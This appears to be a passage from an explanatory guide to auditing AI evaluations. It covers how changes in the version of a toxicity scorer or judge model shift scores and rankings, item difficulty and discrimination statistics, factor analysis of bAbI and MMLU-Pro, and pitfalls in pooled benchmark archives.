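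HELM had tested models with some of these prompts and scored each model's answers around the time it added the model. Its ranking, which put the least toxic model first, therefore mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. A Microsoft model stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because others had moved past it. The recently added models kept their scores. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking was more reliable at the top than in the lower half.

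Perspective had also sorted the prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and many studies report the two groups separately. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers but kept the old prompt labels, models looked less toxic than when the team rescored both, especially on toxic prompts. The old toxic group probably included many prompts that the new version scores as mild, and mild prompts tend to get mild answers. An auditor should therefore rescore everything the scorer labelled, including prompts.

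Copying scores from earlier papers causes the same problem. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a method for making a model's text less toxic, compared its results with figures from an older paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs only months after UDDIA's publication. UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to the other methods than before.

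Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs, the scores and the scoring date. They also advise leaderboard maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model's outputs, and mark or remove any model whose outputs they can't rescore.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study how Perspective behaved, but not to score a new model's answers. After the shutdown, anyone who wants to compare a new model with HELM's old ones will have to score both sets of answers with another tool.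 This is possible because HELM saved its answers, but a study that published only its Perspective scores can't be compared this way.

### When the scorer is a language model

Many auditors now use a language model as the scorer, or *judge*, and providers update and withdraw judges like any other model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They then compared the top 30% that each version would select:

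| Judge | Change in the average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part of it beyond ordinary variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because a judge that scores the same proposals twice will also select somewhat different ones. The new version accounts for only 14 points of Mistral's 59%, the most striking figure. It accounts for most of the change in Gemma's selection, which an auditor who checked only the average would have missed because Gemma's average barely moved.

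A simple correction works only if every score shifts by about the same amount. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. No conversion can rank proposals that have identical scores. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores after a uniform shift, rescoring if the order has changed, and not using a judge that has stopped distinguishing between texts. They suggest first testing a new judge on a small fixed set, which takes about 200 calls.

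Newer judges can be stricter or more lenient than the ones they replace. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scoring became stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, whereas Qwen became more lenient.

Rankings of whole models seem to change less with a new judge than selections of single texts do. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, replaced its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with the newer GPT-5.6-sol and rescored 391 answers from each of 11 models. Most models' scores fell, but the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another, where 1 means the same order. Averaging hundreds of answers cancels out many of the changes in individual scores. But at 0.66 some models change places, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the order of models with similar scores.

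Using one judge for both sets of outputs makes the comparison consistent, but the judge may favour one model. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of systems that answer questions about documents with several versions, rescored all 26,022 answers with a different kind of scorer. The two scorers disagreed on 28% of the answers about software but ranked the systems similarly. The team then checked 306 of those answers by hand and estimated that the original judge was wrong about 2.5% of the answers it had accepted and 5.5% of those it had rejected. Among the accepted answers in the sample, 9 of 30 from a rival system were wrong, compared with none of 144 from the team's own systems. The judge apparently overrated the rival system, although 9 in 30 is not that system's error rate because the sample was not proportional.

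An unchanged judge can also become less reliable, agreeing with people less often when it scores new kinds of material. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift*. For example, a judge that people checked on chatbot answers from 2023 may score a 2026 model's answers incorrectly. The auditor should therefore compare the judge's scores with human labels on a random sample from each model, not only the older one.

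An auditor who uses a judge model to choose between two answers side by side should run each comparison in both orders. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

Long-running audits must distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the model being audited. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) has the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people labelled in advance. These answers never change, so only a change in the judge can alter their average score. When he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, his method detected the change in all 60 runs. He also tried the common shortcut of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition adds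 another chance of error.

### Item difficulty and discrimination

With answers from many models, a reader can also examine the test items. An item's *difficulty index* is its average score across models divided by the highest possible score, so despite the name, a higher index means an easier item. An item's *discrimination* is the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all other items. When discrimination is high, models that do better on the rest of the test tend to score higher on the item.

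Suppose six models answer two questions:

| Score on the other questions | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question X | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Question Y | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Questions X and Y both have a difficulty index of 0.5, but X's discrimination is 0.88 and Y's is −0.88. The better models all got Y wrong, so someone should check whether its answer key is wrong or its wording is ambiguous.

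*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies these measures to records in OpenEval. The analysis covers 567 MMLU questions answered by 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the later and supposedly harder version, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. The difficulty index was between 0.8 and 1 for 373 of the MMLU-Pro questions but only two of the MMLU questions.

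The team warns that the difficulty figures are not comparable because newer models took the newer test, so the figures don't show that MMLU-Pro is easier. They do show that many MMLU-Pro questions were already easy for models from 2024 and later. Every model got the same score on another 22 questions, so those questions couldn't help rank these models.

MMLU-Pro also had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination, as its designers had intended. To check that this wasn't just an effect of difficulty, the team compared questions within five groups based on difficulty index. MMLU-Pro's average discrimination was higher than MMLU's in every group. For questions with an index between 0.2 and 0.4, it was 0.29, compared with 0.14 for MMLU. The difference in the 0.4 to 0.6 group could easily be due to chance, and the easiest group had too few MMLU questions for a useful comparison.

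The figures for MMLU-Pro don't depend much on any one company's models. When the team used 122 models and left out each developer's models in turn, the questions ranked nearly the same in difficulty and discrimination. But the team acknowledges that MMLU-Pro's advantage could come from running the two tests on different sets of models. Models share training data and are often built from one another, so 72 models provide less evidence than 72 unrelated ones would. Running both tests on the same models would give a much better comparison.

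An auditor should be careful about deleting items with low discrimination. These items add little to a ranking, but a request that every model refuses has no discrimination and may still be the audit's most important finding.

### Questions that group by their answers

Item-level records can also show that a test measures something other than its name suggests. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is meant to measure basic deduction. In one question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the answer to what Emily is afraid of is "mouse".

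The OpenEval team used *item factor analysis*, which looks for questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong. If the task measured only deduction, the questions might group by the kind or number of steps they require. They grouped by the answer word instead:

| Correct answer | Mouse | Cat | Wolf | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in group 0 | 225 | 221 | 6 | 0 |
| Questions in group 1 | 0 | 3 | 326 | 0 |
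| Questions in group 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The counts add up to 1,021, although the team describes 1,000 questions, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. The pattern is too strong for this error to matter. Models apparently differ in which animal they tend to name. A model that often answers "wolf", perhaps because people are afraid of wolves, will do well on the questions in group 1 without deducing the answers. If the test had more questions with the answer "sheep", the ranking of the models could change.

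The team treats this as a sign of a possible problem, not proof that the models can't reason. A simple test of the explanation would be to replace the animals with invented words. A model that deduces the answer should do about as well as before, while one that relies on associations with wolves should do worse.

The same kind of analysis was more favourable to MMLU-Pro. Its questions grouped more by the kind of thinking they seemed to require, such as multi-step calculation or factual recall, than by school subject. But GPT-5 drafted the descriptions of these groups and the team revised them, so the descriptions are interpretations.

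### What pooled archives can hide

Shared collections such as OpenEval and Every Eval Ever make it possible to compare models that no single auditor tested together. They also make it easy to compare averages that rest on different questions. In this invented example, model B refuses less often than model A on both kinds of prompt:

| | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
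| Model A | 90 of 900 refused (10%) | 80 of 100 refused (80%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Model B | 16 of 200 refused (8%) | 560 of 800 refused (70%) | 576 of 1,000 (58%) |

Model B's overall refusal rate is more than three times the other model's only because testers mostly sent B risky prompts. The reader should compare the models only on prompts that both responded to. These should be matched by text, because record numbers can be misleading. If few prompts match, the reader can report that the archive doesn't support a comparison.

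Coverage is also hard to count because contributors spell model names differently. In the list of most-tested models that Batzner and colleagues published, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Combining them would move the model from seventh place to second. A program that treats the two spellings as different models would miss about half of the model's results.

Popular models have more repeated runs, which gives them an advantage if the reader keeps each model's best score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while a single run has no such bias. The reader should first remove duplicate records, then average the runs or choose one by a rule written down beforehand.

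When some records are missing settings, an auditor who keeps every record may compare a model that had web search with one that didn't. Keeping only complete records may leave a few careful testers and the models they happened to choose. The auditor can do the analysis both ways. If the ranking of the models changes, the missing settings matter too much for the auditor to trust it.

Effects of the test date are easy to mistake for differences between models, because testers usually run older models earlier. Suppose a tester gave model A a set of election questions in March and model B the same questions in November. B may have had better search results or a newer scorer. A state may have moved its registration deadline, so a correct answer in November no longer matches the March answer key. B's developer may also have trained it on the questions after their publication.

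An auditor can separate some of these explanations by saving the weights of an open-weight model and running it in both months with the same software. If its score falls from 80% to 74%, something other than the models has changed, and she has to find out what before comparing A with B. If its score stays at 80%, the search tool, the answer key and the scorer are less likely to explain a difference between A and B. A stable score doesn't rule out contamination, because the saved model can't have learned from questions published after its training.
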